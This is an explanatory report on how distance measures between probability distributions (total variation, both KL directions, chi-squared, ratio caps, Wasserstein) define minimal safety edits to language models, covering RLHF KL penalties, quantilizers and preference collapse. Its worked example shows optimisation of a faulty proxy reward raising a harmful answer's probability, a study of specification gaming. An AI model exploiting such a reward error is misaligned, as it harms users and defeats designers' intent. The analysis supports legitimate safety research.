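# How the choice of distance between probability distributions decides what counts as a minimal safety intervention

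## What it means to change a model as little as possible

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and assigns each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of a word) a probability of coming next. It draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it (Lambert 2026, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For example, an answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.000027. For any one prompt, two models with the same vocabulary give two probability distributions over the same set of possible answers, so how much the models differ on that prompt is how far apart these distributions are.

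Developers change models for safety by training them further, applying rules while they generate text, or editing their activations, the internal numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. This report calls any such change an intervention and the model before the change the reference model. The safety goal alone does not determine which intervention to make, because a useless model can meet it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) requires every output to pass a yes-or-no test, but notes that a model that only ever produced one permitted sentence would pass. It therefore also requires the new model to stay as close as possible to the reference model.

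In general, a minimal intervention selects the model closest to the reference model among all those that reach the safety goal. "Closest" is undefined until someone chooses how to measure distance.

### Penalties and budgets

Developers write the problem down in two ways. The first puts a price on change:

maximise goal(new) − β · D(new, ref)

Here D is the chosen distance and the coefficient β says how much of the goal one unit of change must buy. The second sets a limit:

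maximise goal(new) subject to D(new, ref) ≤ δ

where δ is a budget. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) uses the penalty in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers: β = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, and larger values hold the model closer to where it began. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, prefer to fix the budget before training and ask how much improvement on the task it can buy. The budget in *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) is likewise the most off-target change that the developer will tolerate.

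The two forms are closely related, because in well-behaved (convex) problems every budget has a matching coefficient, its Lagrange multiplier, that leads to the same model. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training teams of models that talk to each other, uses this relationship by adjusting β during training until the measured change fits the budget. Safety limits can be converted into penalties in the same way. The algorithm in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) turns limits on harmful output into penalty weights that it updates as it runs, and its target is the "closest safe distribution". *BSO* (2026) combines the two forms, describing safety training as maximising reward minus a penalty for change, subject to a separate constraint on safety.

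Penalizing distance with a coefficient and capping it with a budget require the developer to know different things in advance. A coefficient β sets how much progress toward the goal is needed to justify each unit of distance, so it depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the model as halving β, but has no effect under a budget. Theory does not always supply a usable coefficient. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), an ancestor of the reinforcement learning methods now used on language models, had a coefficient with a mathematical guarantee, but it would have made each training step very small, so the method capped the distance between successive versions instead. The developer still has to choose the size of a budget, and a budget of 0.01 permits very different edits depending on which distance it limits.

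### The distances

The reference model gives an answer y probability ref(y), and the new model gives it probability new(y). Sums run over all answers, and logarithms are natural.

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(new, ref) = ½ Σ |new(y) − ref(y)|

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest change in the probability of any event. If the TV is 0.01, no category of answers, however defined, has become more than one percentage point more or less likely.

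*A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) also gives a second interpretation of TV, based on couplings. A coupling draws two samples together so that each follows its own distribution, but the two may depend on each other. TV is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two samples differ.

Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. We draw an answer from the reference model and keep it with probability new/ref, or always if that ratio is at least 1. We therefore keep the first answer with probability 0.8 and always keep the other two. We replace a rejected answer with one whose probability has risen, which here can only be the third. The final answers then have the new model's probabilities, and a replacement happens with probability 0.5 × 0.2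 = 0.1, which is the total variation distance (TV) between the two models. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) describes this rule. Engineers use it to speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens that a large model accepts or replaces.

No coupling can make the two samples agree more than 90% of the time, because they can agree on a given answer no more often than the smaller of its two probabilities, and those minima add up to 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025) builds a best coupling from this overlap, drawing one shared answer from it with probability 1 − TV and two separate answers otherwise. So if the TV is 0.01, one could sample the old and new models together so that they give the same answer 99 times in 100.

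The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) averages the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. It comes in two orders:

Reverse KL = KL(new‖ref) = Σ new(y) log(new(y)/ref(y))

Forward KL = KL(ref‖new) = Σ ref(y) log(ref(y)/new(y))

Reverse KL measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the new model's answers have become than they were under the reference model. Forward KL measures how much less likely the reference model's answers have become under the new model. KL, which researchers often call "KL distance", is not a distance in the mathematical sense, as Lambert notes. One reason is that forward and reverse KL generally give different numbers.

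Chi-squared divergence drops the logarithm:

Chi-squared = Σ new(y) · (new(y)/ref(y)) − 1

It is the average of new/ref on the new model's own answers, minus 1, so a single answer with a huge ratio can dominate the total. The largest ratio does away with averaging as well:

Largest ratio = the maximum over y of new(y)/ref(y)

If the largest ratio of an answer's new probability to its old probability is capped at 2, no answer or set of answers can become more than twice as likely as before. This largest ratio equals 1 when the models agree, so its logarithm gives a measure that starts from zero.

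TV, both KLs and chi-squared belong to one family, the f-divergences:

D_f(new‖ref) = Σ ref(y) · f(new(y)/ref(y))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The function works as a price list for ratios. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, tabulate the common choices: writing t for new/ref, reverse KL has f(t) = t log t, forward KL has −log t, TV has ½|t − 1| and chi-squared has (t − 1)². The largest ratio stays outside the family because it is a maximum and not an average.

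Every distance so far depends on probabilities alone and ignores what the answers mean. If 1% of probability moves from "Yes." to "Yes, of course.", an f-divergence gives the same figure as when it moves from "Yes." to an equally rare insult. The Wasserstein distance removes this blindness at the cost of one more input, a table of prices c(x, y) for moving probability from answer x to answer y:

Wasserstein = the minimum over couplings of Σ pair(x, y) · c(x, y)

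where pair(x, y) is the probability that the coupling draws x from the reference model and y from the new one. It is the least total cost of turning one distribution into the other, and the price table is its ground cost. Set every price between different answers to 1 and the Wasserstein distance becomes TV, since the total cost is then just the chance that the paired samples differ.

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), holds for either order of KL, so a KL of 0.02 guarantees a TV of at most 0.1. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on the symmetry of TV to swap one KL for the other in a guarantee about training. A small TV does not guarantee a small KL, however. If the new model puts 1% on an answer to which the reference model gave zero, the TV may be only 0.01, but the reverse KL is infinite.

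### Two mirror-image edits

One edit to the reference model raises the probability of an answer from one in a million to 1%, and a second edit lowers the probability of a different answer from 1% to one in a million. In both edits, all other answers share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before.

| Distance | (a) One in a million → 1% | (b) 1% → one in a million |
|---|---|---|
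| TV | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Forward KL | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| Reverse KL | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Chi-squared | about 100 | 0.010 |
| Largest ratio | 10,000 | 1.01 |

In edit (a), the answer becomes 10,000 times more likely, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 9.2. Reverse KL weights the logarithm by the new probability, 0.01, which gives 0.092. The other answers each become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.010 and leaves 0.082. Chi-squared weights the ratio itself by 0.01, which gives about 100. Forward KL weights by the old probability, one in a million, so the answer contributes almost nothing, and the total of 0.010 comes from the slight drop in the probability of the other answers. Edit (b) swaps the old and new models, so the two KL values swap as well.

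Reverse KL and chi-squared penalise new behaviour, chi-squared far more steeply, while forward KL penalises lost behaviour. TV does not distinguish the two edits. If the small probability is taken all the way to zero, reverse KL and chi-squared are infinite when an edit adds an answer the original model never gave, and forward KL is infinite when an edit removes an answer completely.

Training a model out of a harmful answer is edit (b), so a reverse KL penalty does little to prevent this safety improvement. But losing a useful skill is also edit (b), and the penalty does little to prevent that either. Yuan and colleagues choose forward KL for this reason, arguing that the main worry in fine-tuning is usually forgotten abilities, not strange new outputs. Reverse KL is better for some other aims. In tests of mathematical reasoning on a small model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better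 results with reverse KL, probably, it suggests, because forward KL kept the model's output more random than mathematics needs.

Forward and reverse KL mostly agree when probabilities change by small factors. Raising an answer's probability from 10% to 11% gives a reverse KL of 0.00054 and a forward KL of 0.00052. Yuan and colleagues show more generally that, for a small enough change to the model's parameters, both KLs reduce to the same quadratic formula. Chi-squared reduces to twice that formula. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when something rare becomes common or something common nearly vanishes. TV is 0.01 for the step from 10% to 11%, the same as for both edits in the table, because it measures the change in percentage points rather than the factor.

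### Which KL a source means

Researchers often swap the names "forward" and "reverse" KL, and doing so in the table would turn 0.082 into 0.010. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) states the usual rule that "forward" puts the fixed distribution first and "reverse" puts the distribution being trained first. This report follows that rule, with the reference model as the fixed distribution. But Xie and colleagues call KL(old‖new) "forward" where they describe their algorithm and "reverse" in an appendix, and Yuan and colleagues call KL(ref‖new) "anchored KL".

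The terms "forward" and "reverse" are even more confusing when the fixed distribution isn't the reference model. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) first defines a target distribution with the desired behaviour, then trains a model towards it, and uses "forward" and "reverse" for divergences between the model and the target. Some of its targets are themselves minimal interventions, because among the distributions that satisfy a requirement they have the lowest KL(target‖reference), which is reverse KL in the terms used here. If the model is flexible enough to match the target, every divergence between the two is minimised when it does, so the choice of divergence doesn't change the optimum. The choice of divergence from the reference model still matters, because it determines the target.

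### What the distance is taken over

After choosing a distance formula, a developer must also decide what to apply it to. Lambert treats prompts and whole answers as the basic units, but a developer can also compare next-token probabilities one position at a time, and then the formulas scale differently. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1.05 times as likely, the whole answer becomes about 131 times as likely, so even a tight cap on the ratio for each token can allow a large change in the probability of an answer. TV can also grow substantially. If it is 0.01 at every token, the TV over answers of 100 tokens can reach 0.63, the chance that at least one of 100 paired draws fails to match.

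KL is tidier because it adds up across tokens. Xie and colleagues use the exact identity that the KL between two distributions over messages equals the expected sum of the KLs at each token. The expectation is over text written by the first model in the formula, which is the new model for reverse KL and the reference model for forward KL. So a developer who averages token-level reverse KLs over a fixed set of documents has not measured the reverse KL between the models' answers.

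The measured distance also depends on the states it is averaged over, meaning the prompts and partial texts that the model has to continue. A model can change completely on medical questions and show no change if the measurement uses only programming questions. Yuan and colleagues average over a general set of inputs that need not resemble the training task, and *SAFE-DRIFT* names a reference distribution of inputs for the same purpose. Xie and colleagues instead average over the conversations that the team of models had before the latest update. Developers can also measure distance between activations instead of outputs. Each of these choices is separate from the choice of formula, so two developers who both report "a KL of 0.01" may have measured different things.

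## One small example solved under each distance

Suppose a user asks about mixing household chemicals and the reference model has four possible answers. It gives a direct answer with probability 0.50, a cautious answer with 0.30, a refusal with 0.15 and a harmful answer with 0.05. A reward model, a program trained to predict how people would rate an answer, scores these answers 1, 2, 0 and 3, respectively. The harmful answer's score of 3 is a mistake. Training maximises this score, which is called a proxy reward because it only approximates what the designers want.

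The mean reward is 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.25. The developer, who does not know about the mistake, wants to raise it to 1.50 with the least possible change:

minimise D(new, ref) subject to mean reward = 1.50

Each distance gives a different new model.

| Distance minimised | Direct (1) | Cautious (2) | Refusal (0) | Harmful (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | .500 | .300 | .150 | .050 |
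| Chi-squared | .447 | .396 | .070 | .087 |
| Reverse KL | .428 | .389 | .085 | .098 |
| Forward KL | .421 | .369 | .096 | .114 |
| TV | .500 | .300 | .067 | .133 |
| Largest ratio | .5625 | .375 | 0 | .0625 |
| Wasserstein, harmful–direct price 0.5 | .250 | .550 | .150 | .050 |
| Wasserstein, harmful–direct price 0.3 | .375 | .300 | .150 | .175 |

All seven new models have a mean reward of 1.50, and each is the smallest edit only under its own distance. The TV edit moves 8.3% of the probability, but it makes the harmful answer 2.67 times as likely. The ratio-cap edit makes no response more than 1.25 times as likely, but it moves 15% of the probability, and its forward KL is infinite because it gives refusals zero probability.

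### Chi-squared and the two KLs

These three distances change the probability of every answer, and one argument gives all three solutions. Under an f-divergence, adding a sliver of probability to an answer costs f′(new/ref) per unit, where f′ is the slope of f. Moving a sliver from one answer to another therefore costs the difference between their two slopes, and it gains the difference between their two rewards. At the minimum, every such move must gain reward at the same price. If one were cheaper than another, the developer could do more of the cheap move and less of the dear one, and reach 1.50 with less change. So the slope has to rise in a straight line with the reward:

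f′(new(y)/ref(y)) = (reward(y) − λ)/β

Here β is the coefficient of the matching penalty and λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the new model gives

new(y) = ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((reward(y) − λ)/β)

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the slope. Wu and colleagues prove this formula for distances whose slope has an inverse and is undefined at a ratio of zero. Both KLs qualify. TV does not, since its slope takes only two values, and plain chi-squared qualifies only while no probability reaches zero.

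For reverse KL the slope is log t + 1, so its inverse is an exponential:

new(y) = ref(y) · exp(reward(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the total 1. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, start from this solution to derive their training methods. In the example β is 2.41, so each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by 1.51. The harmful answer, three points above a refusal, gains on it by a factor of 3.46.

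For chi-squared the slope is 2(t − 1), a straight line, and the reweighting is linear:

new(y) = ref(y) · (1 + k · (reward(y) − 1.25))

The constant k is the required rise in mean reward divided by the variance of the reward under the reference model, 0.25/0.5875 = 0.426. This multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by 1.74 and that of refusals by 0.47. A higher target mean reward needs a larger k. At a target of about 1.72 the multiplier for refusals reaches zero, and above that the formula would give them a negative probability. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) covers such cases with a version of the general solution that cuts probabilities off at zero.

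For forward KL the slope is −1/t, which gives

new(y) = ref(y)/(a − b · reward(y))

with a = 1.560 and b = 0.373 here. The denominators are 1.19 for the direct answer, 0.81 for the cautious one, 1.56 for the refusal and 0.44 for the harmful one, so the harmful answer becomes 2.27 times as likely. No finite denominator can remove an answer completely, which is why forward KL preserves more refusals than chi-squared or reverse KL. The denominators must also stay positive, so a/b has to exceed the highest reward. It is 4.18 in the example. As the target rises towards 3, a/b falls towards 3 too, and the multiplier on the harmful answer climbs towards 20, the point at which that answer would have all the probability.

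The harmful answer gets .087, .098 and .114 under the three distances, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for language models, contains an explanation of that order. Minimising forward KL is equivalent to minimising reverse KL with a distorted reward, and the distortion stretches the top of the scale. The logarithm of new/ref shows this in the example:

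| Step in reward | Chi-squared | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Under reverse KL, every point of reward counts the same. Under forward KL, the step from good to best counts more than twice as much as the step from worst to poor, while under chi-squared the step from worst to poor counts more. A mistake at the top of the scale therefore does the most damage under forward KL and the least under chi-squared.

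The matching penalty coefficients also differ, at 1.18 for chi-squared, 2.41 for reverse KL and 2.68 for forward KL. A developer who switches distances but keeps the old β changes the strength of the penalty as well as its shape.

### Total variation

Moving a given amount of probability between any two answers adds the same TV, so the best move is the one that gains the most reward, from the worst-scored answer to the best-scored one. *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (Charalambous, Tzortzis and colleagues, 2013) studies the general problem of finding the least TV that brings an average to a required level. It shows that the change in the average cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst scores times the probability moved. (Its TV is twice the one used here.) In the example the gap is 3, so raising the average by 0.25 requires moving at least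 0.25/3, or about 0.083, of probability. Moving exactly that much from refusal to harmful answers produces the required rise.

The direct and cautious answers do not change. TV measures changes in percentage points, not ratios, so the rarity of the harmful answer makes no difference, and moving the same amount of probability to an answer that the reference model never gave would add the same distance. If there were a fifth answer with a reward of 4 and a probability of zero, the smallest TV edit would turn 6.25% of the output into that answer. Reverse KL, chi-squared and a ratio cap all rule out answers that the reference model never gave.

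In this example, no coefficient β on a TV penalty singles out the edit in the table. When β is above 3, the penalty outweighs the gain from any move, so the model stays as it is. When β is slightly below 3, every refusal becomes a harmful answer. When β is exactly 3, moving any share of the refusals gives the same score. A developer who wants the edit in the table has to fix the budget or the target instead.

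### The largest ratio

To get the highest mean reward under a cap of M on new/ref, fill each answer to its ceiling of M times its old probability, in order of score, best first, until the probabilities add up to 1. The harmful answer takes 0.05M and the cautious one 0.30M. The direct answer takes the remaining 1 − 0.35M, and nothing is left for refusals. The mean reward is then 1 + 0.4M, which reaches 1.50 at M = 1.25. (For targets below about 1.47 the cap is tight enough that the other answers reach their ceilings first, and some refusals survive.)

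This solution is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed for AI systems whose goals may contain errors. As Carey (2019) describes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, a quantilizer ranks the possible actions by the proxy reward, keeps the top share q of the base distribution, and samples from what remains. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Here q is 0.8, so the quantilizer drops the bottom 20%, which consists of all the refusals and a tenth of the direct answers. Scaling up the rest by 1.25 gives the row in the table.

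The cap limits the harm from answers that the score overrates. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, explains that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. So however bad the harmful answer is, the new model's expected harm from it is at most 1.25 times the base distribution's. The cap gives no such protection for answers that the score underrates. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when there is a limit to how far the proxy can underrate an action, but that pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better one when the proxy can underrate without limit and overrate only so far. For example, if a refusal were really worth 2 on this question, losing all the refusals would lower the true reward by 0.30, more than the 0.25 that the edit was supposed to gain.

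### Wasserstein

The Wasserstein solution depends on the ground cost, the number assigned to moving a unit of probability from one type of response to another. In this example, it is 0.2 between direct and cautious responses, 0.5 between harmful and cautious ones, and 1 between a refusal and any other response. The remaining value, between harmful and direct responses, is first set to 0.5.

When each move between answers has its own distance, the smallest change that raises the reward by a given amount uses the moves that gain the most per unit of distance. Moving probability from the direct answer to the cautious one gains 1 point over a distance of 0.2, or 5 per unit. Direct to harmful gains 2 points over 0.5, or 4 per unit. Refusal to harmful, the move chosen under TV, gains only 3 per unit. The developer therefore moves 0.25 of probability from the direct answer to the cautious one, for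 a total distance of 0.05, and the probability of the harmful answer does not increase.

If the ground distance between harmful and direct answers is lowered to 0.3 and everything else stays the same, moving probability from direct to harmful gains 2/0.3 = 6.7 per unit of distance and becomes the best move. Moving 0.125 of probability this way reaches the target at a transport distance of 0.0375 and raises the harmful answer's probability to 0.175, more than under any other distance in the table. At a ground distance of 0.4, this move and the previous best are equally good. Someone who based ground distances on similarity of wording could easily set this one below 0.4, since a harmful answer may differ from a direct one by a single instruction.

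*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the general rule for a setting where an adversary moves probability to make losses as large as possible. With a suitable weight on the penalty for moving, each outcome moves to wherever the reward minus the weighted penalty is highest.

### How much depends on the example

Among the f-divergences, TV gives the harmful answer the most probability here, but this is not always so. Suppose the reference model never gave cautious answers and gave direct ones 80% of the time instead. Raising the mean reward by the same 0.25 would then put the harmful answer at .133 under TV, .142 under reverse KL and .152 under forward KL. With no cautious answers to promote, more of the gain under both KLs has to come from making the harmful answer more likely.

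The verdict depends even more on the reward. Suppose the designers would actually score the harmful answer −3 but agree with the reward model's other three scores. The reference model's true mean reward is then 0.95. The middle column below shows how each edit from the first table changes that true mean. For the last column, the developer first corrects the reward model, then looks for the smallest change that raises the mean by 0.25, to 1.20.

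| Distance minimised | True reward gained with the faulty score | Harmful answer with the correct score |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | +0.03 | .010 |
| Reverse KL | −0.04 | .017 |
| Forward KL | −0.13 | .022 |
| TV | −0.25 | 0 |
| Largest ratio | +0.175 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, price 0.5 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, price 0.3 | −0.50 | 0 |

With the faulty score, TV does more damage than any other f-divergence. With the correct score, TV turns every harmful answer into a cautious one and leaves direct answers and refusals unchanged, which is probably the edit most designers would have asked for. Both sets of Wasserstein ground distances lead to the same edit, so the disputed distance no longer matters. The two KLs and chi-squared leave some harmful answers in place. Forward KL, which did the least damage to refusals, leaves the most.

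Both results occur because TV puts the whole change where the score is most extreme. This is useful when the extreme scores are right. A developer who is sure which answer is harmful can skip the scoring and ban that answer outright. Concentrating the change is dangerous when the extreme scores are the most likely to be wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines heavy-tailed reward errors, a case where even a KL penalty fails.

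## The KL penalty in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the reverse KL penalty a standard part of training language models. It begins with a model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers, which usually serves as the reference model. People compare pairs of its answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer they will pick. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

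P(people prefer A to B) = exp(reward(A)) / (exp(reward(A)) + exp(reward(B)))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If 60% of people prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so A's reward is higher by log 1.5, or about 0.405. Reinforcement learning then changes the model to

maximise mean reward − β · KL(new‖ref)

where the new model writes the answers and both terms average over a set of prompts.

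### How training code computes the penalty

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the code estimates the KL from the answers the model writes during training. For each token, it takes the log probability under the model being trained and subtracts the log probability under the reference model. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) describes how the reward and the penalty are assigned to tokens. The reward model scores only the complete answer, so that score goes to the last token, while every token gets its own KL penalty.

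Suppose an answer has three tokens. The new model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, so the log ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.05. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 2 added at the last token, the rewards for the three tokens are −0.069, 0 and 2.005. The last token's reward includes a bonus of 0.005 because the new model gives that token a lower probability than the reference model does.

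Such bonuses are legitimate because a single-sample estimate of the KL can be negative, even though the KL itself never is. But they make the estimate noisy. The AlpacaFarm software, which many academic groups have used for RLHF, replaces negative values with zero. This reduces the noise but overstates the KL. Another estimator, ref/new − 1 − log(ref/new), is never negative and is right on average.

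Many recipes use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that also limits how far each update moves the model. It clips the ratio between the probabilities that the current model and the previous round's version give to the same output. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and only the KL penalty ties the model to its starting point.

### From dialogue systems to reasoning models

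The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) traces it to work by Jaques and colleagues, who called it "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and KL control in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a reward model of human preferences in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020. OpenAI extended it to following instructions in general with InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT.

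InstructGPT's developers found that RLHF had lowered scores on public language benchmarks, so they added a second safeguard, a reward for giving high probability to text from the original training data. Lambert shows that, in ordinary fine-tuning, raising the probability of a fixed body of text is the same as minimising KL(text‖new). InstructGPT therefore combined a reverse KL penalty, which discourages new behaviour, with a term similar to forward KL, which discourages losing old behaviour.

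Most RLHF implementations still used a reverse KL penalty in late 2026, according to Lambert. Many recipes for reasoning models, which work through long problems before answering, have dropped it. Lambert lists RAGEN, Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among them, but the list is incomplete, since a technical report may not mention every technique its team used. A program can check the answers to many mathematics and coding problems, which makes the reward harder to exploit than a reward model's estimate of human preferences. The training runs are also much longer, and the penalty would keep the model close to its starting point when developers want it to move away.

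The penalty may also have had less effect in ordinary RLHF than its place in the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the KL reaches a threshold. It cites experiments in which the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the true reward.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

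Without any penalty, a model maximises the objective by always giving the answer with the highest reward, because any probability on other answers lowers the mean reward. If several answers tie for the highest reward, the model can spread probability among them but not over any others. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the training explored every possible text. They cite cases in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where outputs became less fluent and more repetitive.

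A reverse KL penalty changes the problem into a different one. Let the target be the exponential reweighting from the previous section, with Z again the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1. Then

mean reward − β · KL(new‖ref)
= −β Σ new(y) · log( new(y) / (ref(y) · exp(reward(y)/β)) )
= β log Z − β · KL(new‖target)

The first step moves the reward inside the logarithm, and the second divides by Z to turn the denominator into a probability distribution, the target. Since Z does not depend on the new model, maximising the objective means minimising KL(new‖target), which is zero when the new model equals the target.

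The target has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the likelihood. The reference model's probabilities thus represent beliefs about what a good answer looks like, held before anyone has seen the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same result to AI agents and notes that it was already known from earlier work that treats control as a kind of inference.

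This reading explains why the tuned model remains fluent, since a posterior keeps the features of the prior that the evidence does not bear on. It also shows that training can fail either because the reward misses something, which makes the target wrong, or because training does not reach the target. Korbak and colleagues add that a developer can sample from the same target without training, for example by generating answers and discarding some.

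They also argue that the KL term accounts for more of RLHF's success than reward maximisation does. Their evidence is that reward maximisation without KL leads to collapse, while methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. The reasoning models complicate the first piece of evidence, since they remain useful after long training with no penalty. Part of the explanation may be that a checkable problem has many correct solutions with the same reward, so the optimum need not be a single text. Collapse is still a practical concern for these models, and Lambert describes Skywork OR-1 as a recipe for avoiding it.

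The Bayesian reading shows that reverse KL is the right penalty only if one already accepts exp(reward/β) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues call this the standard way to turn a reward into a distribution and say that there are others. They also concede that the reading is little help in choosing β and does not explain the 2022 observation by Bai and colleagues that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during RLHF.

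The choice of β strongly affects the supposed evidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(reward) already measures how strongly people prefer an answer. Dividing the reward by β = 0.1 raises exp(reward) to the tenth power, which amounts to counting the same judgment ten times.

### Why minority answers are cheap to drop

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, that the reward model matches this preference exactly, and that the reference model gives each answer a probability of one half. With β = 0.1, the odds of A become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the tuned model gives A 98% of the time.

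Dropping B entirely would raise the mean reward by 0.203 and the KL by log 2, or 0.693. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty would increase by only 0.069. The optimum still leaves B a small probability because reverse KL keeps getting steeper as an answer's probability approaches zero.

If the new model keeps only a fraction p of the reference model's output, in the same proportions as before, the reverse KL is log(1/p), however long the answers are. This is 2.3 when the model gives up 90% of its old answers and 4.6 when it gives up 99%. With β = 0.1, a gain of half a point of reward is enough to outweigh the penalty for losing 99% of them. A model can therefore lose most of its styles, tones and less popular opinions with only a small penalty, provided that what remains is something it used to write.

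The other distances do not solve the problem. This table gives A's share of the answers when each distance serves as the penalty:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 59.8% | 55.1% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89.2% | 100% |

Forward KL penalises lost behaviour, so it preserves far more of B at β = 0.1, but B still falls from half the answers to about a tenth. Chi-squared removes B completely. At β = 1 the results for the three distances differ much less, and the choice of β matters more than the choice of distance.

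### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model tuned with a reverse KL penalty gives each answer as often as people prefer it only if β = 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability. The second condition almost never holds. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by people's odds. If people prefer A to B by 60:40 and the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the tuned model gives A 93% of the time. If the reference model gives A 10% of the time, the tuned model gives it 14% of the time, so the answer that most people prefer remains rare.

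In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model is so lopsided that the tuned model ignores one side altogether. They prove that replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove the bias. They also connect it to a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

To see how common lopsidedness is, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and compared the two probabilities in each pair. In most pairs one answer was far more likely than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. This comparison may overstate the problem. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter of two texts is often many times as likely, because the probability of a text shrinks with every added token. An opinion that can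 be worded in thousands of ways may also be common in the model's answers even if each wording is rare.

Their remedy is to remove the reference model from the penalty:

maximise mean of (reward(y) − log new(y))

The added term is the new model's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. At the optimum, each answer has probability exp(reward)/Z, which matches people's preferences exactly. The entropy term is equivalent to a reverse KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that assigns every string of tokens the same probability.

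But most strings of tokens are gibberish, which the reward model was not trained to score. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B in this way, its perplexity (roughly the number of tokens it chooses among at each step) rose to over 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore use the entropy term only for answers whose probability under the reference model is above some minimum, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

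With this version, the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards variety. At β = 0.1, the mismatch on Llama-2-7B fell less, from 1.53 to 1.33.

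Matching preferences is also not always the right goal. If 40% of raters choose the wrong answer to a factual question, a model that matched them would be wrong 40% of the time, and collapsing onto the majority answer would improve it. On a question of taste or politics, the same collapse would erase the views of a large minority, but its f-divergence would be the same.

### Experiments that replace the penalty

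Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replace the penalty within direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO runs the formula for the optimum backwards. If the model is optimal for some reward, then

reward(y) = β · f′(new(y)/ref(y)) + constant

where f′ is the slope of the f-divergence. Training adjusts the model until these implied rewards predict which answer people chose. The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

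The cancellation works only if the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability, because each answer with zero probability would add its own unknown term. So the method, like the general formula for the optimum, covers both directions of KL but not TV or plain chi-squared. It also covers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each of two distributions to their midpoint.

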